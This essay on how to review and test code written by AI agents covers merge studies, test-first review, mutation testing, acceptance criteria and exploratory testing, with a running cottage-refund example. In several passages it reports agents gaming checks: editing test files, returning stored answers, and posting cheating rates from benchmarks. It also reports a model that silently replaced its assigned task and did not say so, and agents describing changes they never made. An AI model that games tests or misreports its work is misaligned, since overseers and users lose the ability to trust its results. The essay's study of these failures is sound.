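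Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes did not solve the reported problem or contained bugs, some broke other code, and some were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also flagged more functional failures in its work. With Claude 4 Opus, more of the failures were purely about code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was weaker on quality than the Claude models. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Claude 4.5 Sonnet could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when the grader judged its work, but only half of those that take about 8 minutes when maintainers did.

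These results don't show that reading finds a defect in half of all changes. The 68% baseline shows that a good part of the rejections are a matter of taste, and METR did not let agents respond to feedback, as a human contributor would. The human-written fixes for these issues also averaged about 17 lines, short enough to read closely. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests, so they were more lenient than usual.

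In August 2025 METR compared test scores with manual review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests from the human-written solution 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or type problems, two had other quality problems, and one got the core behaviour wrong. The reviewers estimated that each would take 26 minutes on average to fix, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers needed for such tasks. A formatter and a type checker could have caught some of these problems without anyone reading the code.

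The agents in both METR comparisons dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones do better. The most relevant newer measure is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote down what would make them refuse a change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A solution that breaks any of these blocking rules scores zero, and other solutions get a weighted quality score.

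One task was to write a helper routine that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of each long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same output either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if somebody later changes where the helper sends warnings, each long warning will be split between two places. Under the maintainers' rules, this flaw is a reason to reject the code.

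In June 2026 Opus 4.8 had the best score, 34.3%, on the benchmark's main set of 100 tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, put Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 53.3% on version 1.1. On version 2.0, which has larger tasks and stricter rules, they scored 45.5% and 42.8%. The share of solutions that clear every blocking rule is at least as high as the score, because a mergeable solution can still lose points for quality. The tasks are deliberately hard, so agents should do better on everyday work.

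Senior SWE-Bench (Snorkel AI, 2026) is a similar test that asks for solutions that are both correct and "tasteful". In July, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each met this standard on 33 tasks, or 34.7%. All three succeeded on only 13 of the same tasks, and at least one succeeded on 55. So reviewers will still find plenty to object to in strong agents' work on difficult tasks, and it is hard to predict which tasks one strong agent will get wrong from another's results.

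Reading can also miss problems in code that passes its tests. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged agent-written changes that were meant to make software faster. When measured, 18 delivered the improvement, and 9 gave no significant gain or made the software slower. Reviewers can judge from the code whether a new algorithm should be faster, but they need to run the program to confirm that it is.

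### Why agents' code may be harder to read well

A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change won't work. Spinellis argued in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (May 2026) that AI assistance removes this barrier. If the agent's change already passes the automatic checks, nothing forces reviewers to test their understanding, and they may approve code they wrongly believe they understand. He points to research in which people overestimated how well they could explain everyday devices such as a can opener or a photocopier, and suspects the same holds for algorithms and software designs.

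He adds that AI-written code shows fewer signs of its errors. People make slips, misapply rules and lose track of the specification, and another person who thinks differently may spot the resulting errors. A language model produces likely continuations of text, so its faulty code tends to look plausible too. Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system and check less for oneself, adds to the problem. In other fields, people working with automated advice accept more wrong suggestions and notice fewer of the problems the system missed. A code reviewer could overlook a missing permission check in the same way.

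Spinellis reasons from psychology and how the models work, and reports no experiment on people reviewing code. The professionals who read code in Basili and Selby's study are a partial counterexample, because they judged fairly well what share of the defects they had found. But their method made them write down what each piece of code did, which restores the barrier Spinellis describes. Someone reviewing an agent's change could do the same by writing a one-line summary of each routine before reading the agent's comments.

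In about 15% of the reviews in the Cisco study, authors added notes for the reviewers explaining the change, and reviewers found far fewer defects in those changes. Authors may have fixed their mistakes while writing the notes, or reviewers may have merely checked that the code matched the notes and stopped asking whether it should be there at all. Smart Bear examined 300 such reviews, saw many reviewers arguing with the notes, and chose the first explanation. Conley found the second more convincing, and wanted to know how often reviewers had found defects in the lines that authors had annotated. This disagreement matters more now than it did in 2006, because agents attach fluent explanations to nearly everything they write.

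When a colleague wrote the code, a reviewer can ask them why they wrote it that way, and knows what to look for. Glyph contrasts an experienced colleague, who may have old habits from another language, with a junior one, who may test too little. Both learn from review comments, so the reviewer can gradually look less hard for mistakes those colleagues used to make. A reviewer can also ask an agent for its reasons, but the answer may be a plausible account composed afterwards, and a correction may not carry over to the agent's next task unless somebody writes it down.

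Reviewers say they are wary of AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed people on how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation, once it had passed its automatic checks. For refactors, which reorganise code without altering its behaviour, 146 people were less willing if an AI had written the change and 21 were more willing. For added tests, 81 were less willing and 39 were more willing. Experience with code review made no detectable difference. These are stated intentions, however, and *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub get no review at all.

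### The case for reading everything, and its price

The argument for reading all the code rests mainly on responsibility. Three Dots Labs' *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it*, published in August 2026 by advocates of careful software design, starts with a seemingly simple feature that came to 50,000 lines. The code appeared to work, but the author could not risk an outage in a serious product. People who write code by hand know the whole context and come across edge cases as they go. With an agent's code, nobody has that context until somebody rebuilds it. A developer who passes the code on unread moves that work to a colleague, and one who reads only the tests has to hope that the agent covered every case. The post advises developers to "read and understand the damn code", because whoever ships it is responsible for it.

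Glyph takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that people tire and overlook things even when they are looking for them, so teams should not rely on review to catch bugs at all. Instead, they should use tests, linters (programs that flag common mistakes) and security scanners, and add an automatic check whenever a reviewer notices an agent's mistake. Neither side measures how many defects its approach lets through. Glyph's point about fatigue is sound, but his remedy works best for mistakes that recur, and a missing permission check in a new feature may not resemble any earlier mistake.

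Reading takes a long time at the volumes agents produce. At 400 lines an hour, the 50,000-line feature would take 125 hours. Czerwonka and colleagues cite a survey in which developers spent about six hours a week reviewing, and at that rate one person would need 21 weeks to read the feature. Reading also interrupts the reviewer's own work. At Microsoft, the median change waited about 24 hours for all its approvals.

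Even people who argue for reading code leave some of it unread. The Three Dots Labs post describes often skipping the code that controls how pages look, as long as the pages look right and work. Entropic Thoughts calls review the last quality measure to give up, but describes reading only the most important 300 lines per developer per day as tempting. An agent can produce that much in a few minutes, so choosing the right 300 lines would matter a great deal.

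## Reviewing the tests and specifications

A reviewer who can read only a few hundred lines a day might well choose to read the tests. Each test describes a situation and the result the program should give, so the reviewer can check the test against the original request without working out how the program gets that result. A specification is even shorter because it leaves out how the program works.

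In the cottage example, the agent's tests for the refund change check that a customer who cancels thirty days ahead gets the full price back and that one who cancels three days ahead gets nothing. Anyone who knows the company's refund rule can confirm both in a minute, including people who can't program. For this reason, the software company madewithlove advises reviewers to open the test file first and ask whether the feature should really do what the tests expect. In its example, an agent charges a late fee of €25 after 30 days when the business rule is €12 after 14 days, and the agent's test passes because it expects the same wrong fee. madewithlove suggests that a product owner may be better placed to judge the tests than the strongest programmer.

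That advice comes without data and assumes that agents no longer make small mistakes such as off-by-one errors. Maintainers in METR's merge study still found bugs in AI-written changes that had passed their tests.

The reading saved is also less than one might expect. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied pull requests from six large open-source projects, in which contributors changed about 14 million lines of tests and 36 million lines of production code. The ratio ranged from about one line of tests for every eight of production code in Moby to nearly two for every three in Flink. At the average ratio, a 400-line change contains about 115 lines of tests, which take about 17 minutes to read at 400 lines an hour.

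### Wrong tests and missing tests

Test review can go wrong because a test requires the wrong result or because a test is missing. A reviewer who knows the rule can spot a wrong result, like the late fee. A missing test is harder to notice because there is nothing to look at. Both refund tests are correct, but neither covers cancelling exactly 14 days ahead or trying to cancel a stranger's booking, and neither checks for the confirmation email. A reviewer could approve both tests and let all four flaws through.

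Some tests check too little. A test might cancel a booking and check only that the program didn't crash. Programmers often replace outside services with stand-ins, called mocks, so that tests don't charge real cards or send real emails. A test that directly calls a routine that sends refund emails, using a mock mail server, would pass even if nothing else in the program calls that routine.

*When Testing Meets Code Review* (Spadini, Aniche and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier research in which about half of the projects studied had bugs in their test code. Most of these bugs raised false alarms, which waste time but get noticed. Others let real defects through silently. The researchers also used nine properties of a file to predict whether it would contain a defect. The least useful was whether the file held tests or production code. They concluded that tests deserve as much review as other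 code.

The list of questions that helps a reviewer spot missing code also helps find missing tests, if the reviewer writes it before opening the test file. Reading the agent's tests first makes missing tests harder to notice, because the agent's cases can start to look like the complete set.

### Does it help to read the tests first?

Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Driven Code Review*, tested this with 92 developers, 77 of whom had at least two years of professional experience. Each developer reviewed one or two changes to JPacman, a small open-source game, in a browser tool that resembled GitHub. One change added a feature and its tests, and the other reorganised existing code and added a test. Across the production and test code of the two changes, the researchers planted nine defects, such as a wrong boundary check, and five maintainability issues, such as misleading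 names.

The tool randomly assigned each review to show the tests first, the production code first, or only the production code. Developers in the first two groups could switch between the tests and the code. There was no time limit, and a comment counted only if it correctly identified the problem in the right place.

| What reviewers saw | Production defects found | Production maintainability issues found | Test defects found | Test maintainability issues found | Average time |
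|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests first | 28% | 8% | 40% | 18% | 7 min 11 s |
| Production code first | 33% | 21% | 17% | 13% | 6 min 27 s |
| Production code only | 28% | 18% | – | – | 5 min 29 s |

Only two differences between the two reading orders were statistically significant. Developers who started with the tests found more defects in the tests and fewer maintainability issues in the production code. The result held when the researchers controlled for experience, time spent and which change the developer reviewed. The odds of finding a test defect were about 3.5 times as high for developers who saw the tests first. Two outside raters, who didn't know which order each reviewer had used, judged the two groups' comments equally good.

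This looks like a reasonable tradeoff for a team short of time. It finds fewer maintainability issues, which usually do less harm, but more test defects, which can hide other defects for years. It took no measurable extra time. However, the percentages are based on a handful of planted faults, and the experiment was too small to detect modest differences.

The experiment does not support the idea that tests help reviewers understand the code well enough to find its defects. Developers who never saw a test found 28% of the production defects, the same share as those who started with the tests. The experiment also does not support reading the tests instead of the code, because no group read only the tests.

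In a survey of 103 developers, 18% said they always or almost always started a review with the tests, and 40% said they never or almost never did. Many considered tests less important, and some followed the order of files in their review tool. A team could therefore change the habit with little effort by listing the tests first.

Reviewers also comment on tests less often than on production code. Sun and colleagues repeated the 2018 study on GitHub, using 68,892 pull requests. When a pull request changed both kinds of file, reviewers commented on 35.9% of the production files and 26.7% of the test files. About three quarters of the reviewers left their first comment on production code. Of 770 comments on tests that the researchers classified, 54.8% suggested improvements to tests that already worked, such as better names or less repetition, and only 5.5% pointed out defects. Like the similar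 figures for production code, these percentages describe what reviewers commented on and don't measure what share of defects they found.

Automation may have made people less careful. Reviewers in pandas and Spark commented on tests less after the projects adopted GitHub Actions, which can run a project's tests on every pull request. In three of the other projects, reviewers had commented on so few tests that Sun and colleagues could not detect a decline. The mix of topics reviewers raised did not change significantly. Sun and colleagues expect the problem to grow as AI models write tests in bulk, because reviewers may have neither the attention nor the motivation to check them. They did not test that prediction.

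### How well people judge a single assertion

Reading the tests helps only if people can tell a correct assertion from an incorrect one. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested this with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a description and an AI-written assertion that was supposed to hold for every result the function could return. They judged whether each assertion was correct and reported how confident they were.

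One of the functions, `has_close_elements`, takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and should return true if any two numbers in the list are closer together than the threshold. An AI model wrote an assertion for it that passes if the function returns false, or if some pair of numbers `i` and `j` from the list is closer than the threshold. The assertion includes only pairs that meet the condition `if i != j`, to avoid comparing a number with itself. It contains two errors, although it resembles the description.

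The assertion accepts any false answer, so a function that always returns false would pass. That function would be wrong for the numbers 1.0 and 1.1 with a threshold of 0.5, where the correct answer is true.

The assertion also mishandles repeated numbers. For 2.0 and 2.0 with the same threshold, the right answer is again true, because the numbers are zero apart. But `if i != j` compares the numbers instead of their positions in the list, so it discards the only pair and the assertion fails a correct function. An agent that has to make its tests pass might then change the function to return the wrong answer.

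Only 17.6% of the programmers who saw an incorrect assertion for this function recognised that it was wrong, while 76.9% of those who saw a correct one recognised that it was right. Across all the functions, programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Neither general experience nor experience with Python, assertions or AI tools predicted who would do better.

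At the rates in the experiment, a reviewer's approval adds little assurance. Suppose an agent writes 100 assertions of this kind and 10 are wrong. A reviewer would accept about 67 of the 90 correct assertions and 5 of the 10 wrong ones, so about 7% of the accepted assertions (5 of 72) would be wrong, compared with 10% before the review. The reviewer would also reject 28 assertions, 23 of them correct, and someone would have to spend time on each.

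The programmers might have done better with ordinary tests, which the experiment didn't include. A single example, such as "cancel exactly 14 days ahead and get the full price back", is easier to check than a general rule about every possible answer. Programmers did judge assertions more accurately when they contained simple arithmetic equalities or type checks. On the other hand, the functions were short and came with clear descriptions, which reviewers of real changes often lack.

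The researchers added explanatory comments to some assertions, but even accurate ones did not significantly improve the programmers' judgement. Comments that left out one of the assertion's requirements led to less accurate judgements than accurate comments did, but programmers who read them were more confident than those who had no comment. An agent's fluent account of what its tests cover may therefore make a reviewer more confident without making them more accurate.

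In a follow-up, the researchers asked ten developers to think aloud. Many compared the assertion with the description clause by clause, which works well when a clause is plainly missing but poorly when every clause seems to be there. Those who tried an input that would break the assertion usually did so only after becoming suspicious. Developers who relied on intuition were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. In the experiment with 86 programmers, those who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for those who accepted it. A sensible habit would be to try two or three awkward inputs on every important assertion, such as a repeated value, an empty list or a value exactly at the limit. The researchers didn't test whether this improves accuracy, but a repeated value does expose the second error in `has_close_elements`.

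### Tests written by the agent that wrote the code

When the same agent writes the code and the tests, a misunderstanding can end up in both. An agent that misreads "at least 14 days" in a refund rule as "more than 14 days" may well write a test that expects no refund at exactly 14 days, and that test will pass.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how strongly faulty code affects the tests that AI models write for it. They took 318 Java methods with real bugs from open-source projects, along with the developers' fixed versions. Eleven models wrote tests from both the buggy and the fixed versions, and the researchers ran every test on both. A test that passes on the buggy code but fails on the fixed code checks for the buggy behavior.

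When the models were given the buggy code, 3.8% of their tests required the buggy behavior and 3.0% caught the bug. When they were given the fixed code, 0.5% required the buggy behavior and 8.5% would have caught the bug. Most of the other tests that passed on the buggy code also passed on the fixed code, so they could not reveal the bug. In one case, a method was supposed to report whether two pieces of text had the same contents, even if Java stored them as different types. The buggy version returned false whenever the types differed, and the model wrote a test that required that result.

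Models that wrote a higher share of bug-catching tests when shown fixed code also tended to copy bugs more often when shown buggy code (a correlation of 0.72). The models date from 2025, but this pattern gives little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

The models caught more bugs when they wrote tests without seeing the code. The researchers had each model describe what the method should do, then write tests from the description alone. The share of tests that copied the bug fell to 2.7%, and the share that caught it rose to 4.5%. On average, the models caught the bugs in 73 of the 318 methods, up from 45. Giving the model both the description and the code had little effect.

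A team could ask a second agent to write tests from the request without seeing the first agent's code. This should reduce copying from that code, but both agents can still misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that AI-written test suites caught at most about 30% of the faults in AI-written code, even when researchers supplied a description of the correct behaviour and inputs that would trigger the faults. If a change has a 30% chance of containing a defect, passing a suite that catches 30% of defects lowers that chance only to 23%.

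Agents also sometimes make a check pass without doing the work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes programming tasks that made this easy, because an agent could edit the test file or write a program that recognised the tested inputs and returned stored answers. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat in this broad sense. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

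The cheating rate depends heavily on the scenarios. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety runs a similar benchmark called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on that benchmark, 11%, while the next best model cheated 39% of the time. These figures can help a team choose an agent, but they don't show how often it will cheat on everyday work.

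A reviewer can check for the most obvious form of cheating in a minute or two by looking at how the agent changed existing tests. The request should justify any deleted assertion, disabled test or changed expected value. The refund change, for example, gives the agent no reason to alter a test of price calculations.

### Measuring a test suite by breaking the program

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects mistakes, without anyone reading the whole suite. A tool copies the program, makes one small change, such as replacing "more than" with "at least", and runs the tests on the altered copy, called a mutant. If a test fails, the suite has caught the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant has survived, so the tests would miss the same mistake in the real program. The tool repeats this for many small changes. The mutation score is the share of mutants caught, leaving out any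 that behave exactly like the original program.

Suppose the core of the refund code refunds the price if more than 14 days remain, refunds nothing otherwise, and then marks the booking as cancelled. The agent's two tests check the refund at 30 days and at 3 days.

| Mutant | Test at 30 days (expects full refund) | Test at 3 days (expects no refund) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund if 14 or more days remain | Passes | Passes | Survives |
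| Refund if more than 15 days remain | Passes | Passes | Survives |
| Refund if more than 13 days remain | Passes | Passes | Survives |
| Refund if fewer than 14 days remain | Fails | Fails | Caught |
| Always refund | Passes | Fails | Caught |
| Never refund | Fails | Passes | Caught |
| Refund $0 instead of the price | Fails | Passes | Caught |
| Don't mark the booking as cancelled | Passes | Passes | Survives |

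The tests run every line of this code, so a coverage report would show 100%, but they catch only four of the eight mutants, a mutation score of 50%. Three of the surviving mutants concern the deadline, which leads the reviewer to ask what should happen at exactly 14 days and to find the defect by checking the original request. The fourth survives because no test checks whether the cottage becomes available to other guests again.

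A high score can still mislead. If the reviewer tells the agent to improve the score, it may add a test at exactly 14 days and take the expected result from its own code, which refunds nothing on that day. That test catches the "14 or more" and "more than 13" mutants and raises the score to six out of eight, or 75%. But it passes only because of the defect, and will fail if somebody corrects the deadline. A person who writes the same test from the company's rule will expect a refund, so the test will fail on the agent's code straight away. The surviving mutants are therefore most useful as questions for a person who knows what the code should do.

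Mutation testing can't detect missing code. The refund change has no permission check, so the tool has nothing to alter. It would do slightly better with the unsent email. If no test runs the email routine, every mutant in it survives, so the reviewer at least learns that the code is untested. If the agent wrote a test that calls the routine directly, that test may kill every mutant while customers still get no email.

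Running the tests takes mostly computer time, but people have to examine the mutants that survive. Some of these behave exactly like the original program. If the system counts whole days, for example, "15 or more" and "more than 14" mean the same thing, and no test can distinguish them. If a 400-line change produces 200 mutants, 40 survive, and each survivor takes two minutes to judge, examining them takes 80 minutes. Reading the change at 400 lines an hour would take 60. A reviewer with less time could look only at the survivors in code that handles money or access rights.

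Studies comparing these scores with actual bug-finding suggest caution. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage tracked bug-finding at least moderately when models wrote tests from bug-free code. This relationship did not hold for tests written from buggy code, which is the case reviewers of an agent's work should worry about. Mutants are also mostly tiny edits, and Bertolino and Strigini warned that such planted faults do not closely resemble real ones in complex software.

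A mutation score still seems to give a reviewer information that their own impression doesn't. Kaufman and Murali asked programmers to rate how completely each correct assertion described its function, and the ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with an independent measure based on how many planted bugs each assertion could catch.

### Agreeing on the behaviour before the code exists

A person can also review what the agent intends to build before it writes any code. Many agents will produce a plan on request, and the person who wants the feature can write acceptance criteria, a short list of results they must see before accepting the work. Kaufman and Murali describe proposals that go further, in which AI models turn a developer's intentions into tests, assertions or formal specifications, and the developer reviews those instead of the full program. These proposals assume that people can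 judge such documents accurately, and the 49% result casts doubt on that for dense logical assertions.

Plain examples avoid part of the difficulty, because the person states the right answer and doesn't have to judge somebody else's. For the refund feature, the criteria might be:

- A customer who cancels 14 calendar days before arrival, at any time of day, gets the full price back, and one who cancels 13 days before gets nothing.
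- A customer who tries to cancel someone else's booking gets an error, and no money moves.
- A customer who gets a refund also receives a confirmation email.
- A customer who presses the cancel button twice gets only one refund.

To write this list, the company has to decide whether it counts calendar days or hours, which an agent might otherwise decide without telling anyone. Reviewing the agent's plan can also prevent duplicate code. If the plan includes a new currency conversion routine, someone who knows the system can point out that one already exists before anybody has to review the new one.

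Writing criteria can be worth the time even if it works only occasionally. In the invented figures used earlier for the refund change, an hour spent checking access rights removed $3,000 of the $5,000 expected harm from a missing permission check. Fifteen minutes of writing criteria would match that rate by removing $750, which requires a 15% chance of preventing the permission fault. The actual chance is unknown. The list above was written after the flaws were known, and a real author would probably forget something.

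Correcting a misunderstanding at this stage also saves review time. Agents can rewrite 400 lines quickly, but a person then has to check the new version. A ten-page plan saves less time, because people will skim it as they skim code. It makes sense to limit the criteria to the behaviour that matters most and let the agent decide the rest.

Approving a plan does not ensure that the agent followed it. Agents sometimes describe changes they never made, and could likewise depart from a plan. Each criterion therefore needs a check on the finished program. Someone can write a test for it, preferably without looking at the agent's code, or try it in the running software. For a few critical properties, a tool may be able to prove that the code meets a formal version of the criterion, but the proof does not show that the criterion itself is right.

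## Checking the software by using it

Some acceptance criteria are easiest to check by running the program. To find out whether a customer who gets a refund also receives an email, a tester can cancel a booking and look in the mailbox. The tester needs a working copy of the system and a clear idea of what should happen, but doesn't need to read any code.

### Trying out the refund change

The tester starts with something a customer wants to do, such as get a refund for a holiday they can't take. For the cottage company, the tester runs a copy of the booking system with a payment service in test mode and a mailbox that catches outgoing email, then creates two customers with several bookings each. Before each step, the tester writes down the expected result, because almost any outcome can look reasonable afterwards.

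The tester starts with an easy case, cancelling a booking 30 days ahead. Then the tester varies the input by cancelling 15, 14 and 13 days ahead, and varies the order by changing a booking's dates before cancelling it, or pressing the cancel button in two browser tabs. After each step, the tester checks the screen, the stored booking, the payment service's list of refunds, the mailbox and the error log, because the screen may show a refund that never happened. Finally, the tester logs in as the second customer and tries to cancel the first customer's booking by changing the booking number in the request.

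The tester records any difference from the expected result and the steps that produced it. In this session, the tester would find the wrong deadline and the unsent email. They would also find the missing permission check, but only because they thought of trying someone else's booking. They would not find the duplicated currency conversion or any other maintainability issue.

In *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, the software developer Willison (2025) describes much the same routine of putting the system into a known state, running the changed code, checking the effect, and then trying edge cases. He considers this step mandatory even when automated tests exist, and says that almost every time he skipped it, he quickly regretted it. This is one experienced developer's account, but controlled experiments have measured what manual testing finds.

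### Scripts and exploration

Exploratory testers decide what to try as they go. In scripted testing, someone writes the steps and expected results in advance, and the tester follows them.

*Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013) describes two experiments that compared scripted and exploratory testing on jEdit, an open-source text editor with both real and planted defects. In the original experiment, published in 2007, 79 students tested one set of features with a script they had written and another by exploring, with 90 minutes for each. In the repeat, 51 students did the same without a time limit. In *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues, 2014), 24 professionals and 46 students each had 90 minutes to test jEdit. Half explored, and the other half had to both write and run their scripts in that time.

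| Experiment | Approach | Average hours, including writing scripts | Average defects found per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 original | Exploratory | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| | Scripted | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| 2013 repeat | Exploratory | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| | Scripted | 19.5 | 6.1 |
| Afzal and colleagues | Exploratory | 1.5 | 8.3 |
| | Scripted | 1.5 | 1.8 |

In the two student experiments, exploratory and scripted testers did not differ significantly in the number of defects they found, but the scripts took many hours to write. In the repeat experiment, exploratory testers found 1.49 defects per hour and scripted testers found 0.33. Excluding the time spent writing scripts, scripted testers found 1.32 per hour, which is not significantly lower. In Afzal and colleagues' experiment, exploratory testers found about 5.6 defects per hour and scripted testers about 1.2, probably in large part because the scripted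 testers spent much of their time writing scripts.

The script-writing time in the repeat may be too high, since the students' grades depended partly on the quality of their scripts. Nearly all of them also did the scripted testing first, so they had more practice by the time they explored. The larger problem with applying these results today is that an agent can draft a script in minutes. If people only have to review and follow it, exploration could lose most of its advantage in defects per hour. None of the experiments here measured this.

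Exploration may have other advantages. In the repeat, 23% of explorers' reports were false alarms or duplicates, compared with 28% for scripted testers. Itkonen and Mäntylä suspect that people following a script report each mismatch without considering what it means. Afzal and colleagues found no significant difference in false reports, but 45% of the defects explorers found were severe or critical, compared with 26% for scripted testers. In the student experiments, the two approaches found similar kinds of defects.

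Two people exploring for an hour each may find more defects than one person exploring for two hours. In the repeat, the students had an average of 24 known defects to find with each approach, and a typical explorer found about 23% of them. LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) cites a similar estimate by Capers Jones, that most forms of testing find around 30% of the defects present. Together, though, the 51 explorers found 40 of the 48 known defects. Students who explored for longer did not find more (the correlation between hours and defects was 0.03), while those who spent longer running scripts did (0.45). Many explorers said they didn't know the program well enough, and some were unsure where to test next.

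The editor also had many defects. Its search feature had about six per 1,000 lines, which would mean two or three in a 400-line change. Itkonen and Mäntylä warn that their results may not apply when defects are rare, and suggest exploring first to find most of the defects, then using more rigorous methods for the rest.

*Exploratory Testing* (2017) recommends a mix of scripted and exploratory testing. Based on focus groups with practitioners, it describes five levels between a full script and complete freedom. More freedom lets testers use their skill and creativity, but covers the requirements less reliably and makes defects harder to reproduce. For the refund change, the acceptance criteria could serve as a short script, followed by twenty minutes of trying whatever looks suspicious.

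### Features that pass their tests and still fail

In *The Structural Engineer's Other Job*, software developer Meiklejohn (2026) describes an app for concertgoers that he builds mostly with AI agents. An agent also wrote most of its tests, more than 150 of which operate the app through a browser. When a user says they will attend a show, the app is supposed to save this and tell their friends in a post. The code looked right when Meiklejohn reviewed it, and the tests passed, but a few days later he noticed that no posts were appearing.

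The button worked, and the app saved the attendance. But for some shows, the code that created the post passed an empty value to a database field that required an identifier. The database rejected the value, and the error handling hid the failure. The agent's test had checked that the button was on the page, but it didn't check the feed for the post.

Meiklejohn found several more bugs of this kind. A button for posting did nothing when tapped. A link to watch a show live disappeared every evening because the program mishandled time zones and treated that night's show as the previous day's. The tests never ran at the time of a show. He thinks the agent tests what it built, such as a button or a form, when it should test what the user is trying to do.

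Using the software can also show that a feature does what the company requested without doing what customers need. Suppose a family wants to shorten its stay by one night. The refund feature works as the company asked, but the family has to cancel the whole booking and make a new one at a higher price. No test would fail, because nobody thought of this case, but a tester who tries to shorten a stay will soon find the problem. LeadDev describes how Sam Aaron, who develops music software, has AI models build rough prototypes because using them gives him better feedback than imagining them.

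Aaron's work also shows that trying out software can mislead a reviewer. He asked a model to run an existing sound engine, SuperCollider, inside a web browser. Half an hour later he had a demo that played sound, but the model had failed at the task and written its own synthesizer instead, without reporting the change. Someone who only listened to the demo would have approved it.

Software written by AI agents still fails often enough in use to make testing worthwhile. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) has models build complete web applications from descriptions of less than a page, then has an AI agent click through typical tasks in them. On December 3, 2026, applications built by the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 83.5% of these tests. A test fails if any of its steps fails, so about one task in six had at least one broken step. Nobody had reviewed or corrected these new applications,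 so the figure doesn't directly apply to changes in an existing product.

### What ordinary use leaves hidden

Testers won't find a missing permission check by using the software as an ordinary customer would, and even if they act like attackers, they will find only the security holes they think to test for.

Using the software can also miss defects that appear only with rare inputs, especially when several conditions must coincide. Afzal and colleagues counted how many inputs or conditions each defect needed before it showed. Of the defects that exploratory testers found, 65% were visible immediately or needed one input, and only 10% needed three or more. Nobody knows how many harder defects remained, so these figures aren't detection rates. But an afternoon of testing could easily miss a refund that goes wrong only for a customer who paid in two currencies and then changed the dates.

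One person with one browser also creates almost no load, so the tester won't see what happens when 500 customers cancel during a storm. Timing faults are just as hard to trigger by hand. For example, the system might accept both bookings if two customers book the same cottage within a fraction of a second. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* describes a survey by New Relic, which sells monitoring software. In that survey, the weak spots of AI-written code included edge cases, simultaneous operations and complex changes to stored data, which often surface only once real users arrive.

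### How much sixty clean uses prove

If a tester tries the program many times and it never fails, simple mathematics limits how often it could be failing. Suppose the program fails in a share $p$ of uses. The chance of $n$ clean uses in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

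After 60 clean uses, the failure rate could still be as high as 5%. If it were higher, 60 clean uses in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the tester needs 3,000 clean uses. At two minutes each, 60 uses take two hours and 3,000 take 100 hours. If the company handles 10,000 cancellations a year, a failure rate of 0.1% still means about ten failures a year.

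The calculation assumes that:

- The tester draws the uses at random from what real users will do.
- Each use is independent of the others.
- The program and the conditions it runs in stay the same.
- The tester notices every failure.

A developer's own testing usually meets only the third of these conditions, and often not even that one. Developers try the cases they had in mind when they asked for the feature. They use a fresh test account instead of one with six years of bookings, and they test during working hours, when Meiklejohn's live link was working. Cancelling the same booking thirty days ahead sixty times provides little more evidence than doing it once. If developers fix something halfway through, the earlier uses without failures tested a different program.

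If a tester notices only 70% of failures, as in Basili and Selby's experiment, the bound rises to roughly $4.3/n$, or 7% after 60 uses.

A team can come closer to meeting the assumptions by sampling past use. The cottage company could pick 60 past cancellations at random, recreate them in the copy of the system, and check each refund against the rule. This works for refunds because customers have cancelled before, but a completely new feature has no past cases to sample.

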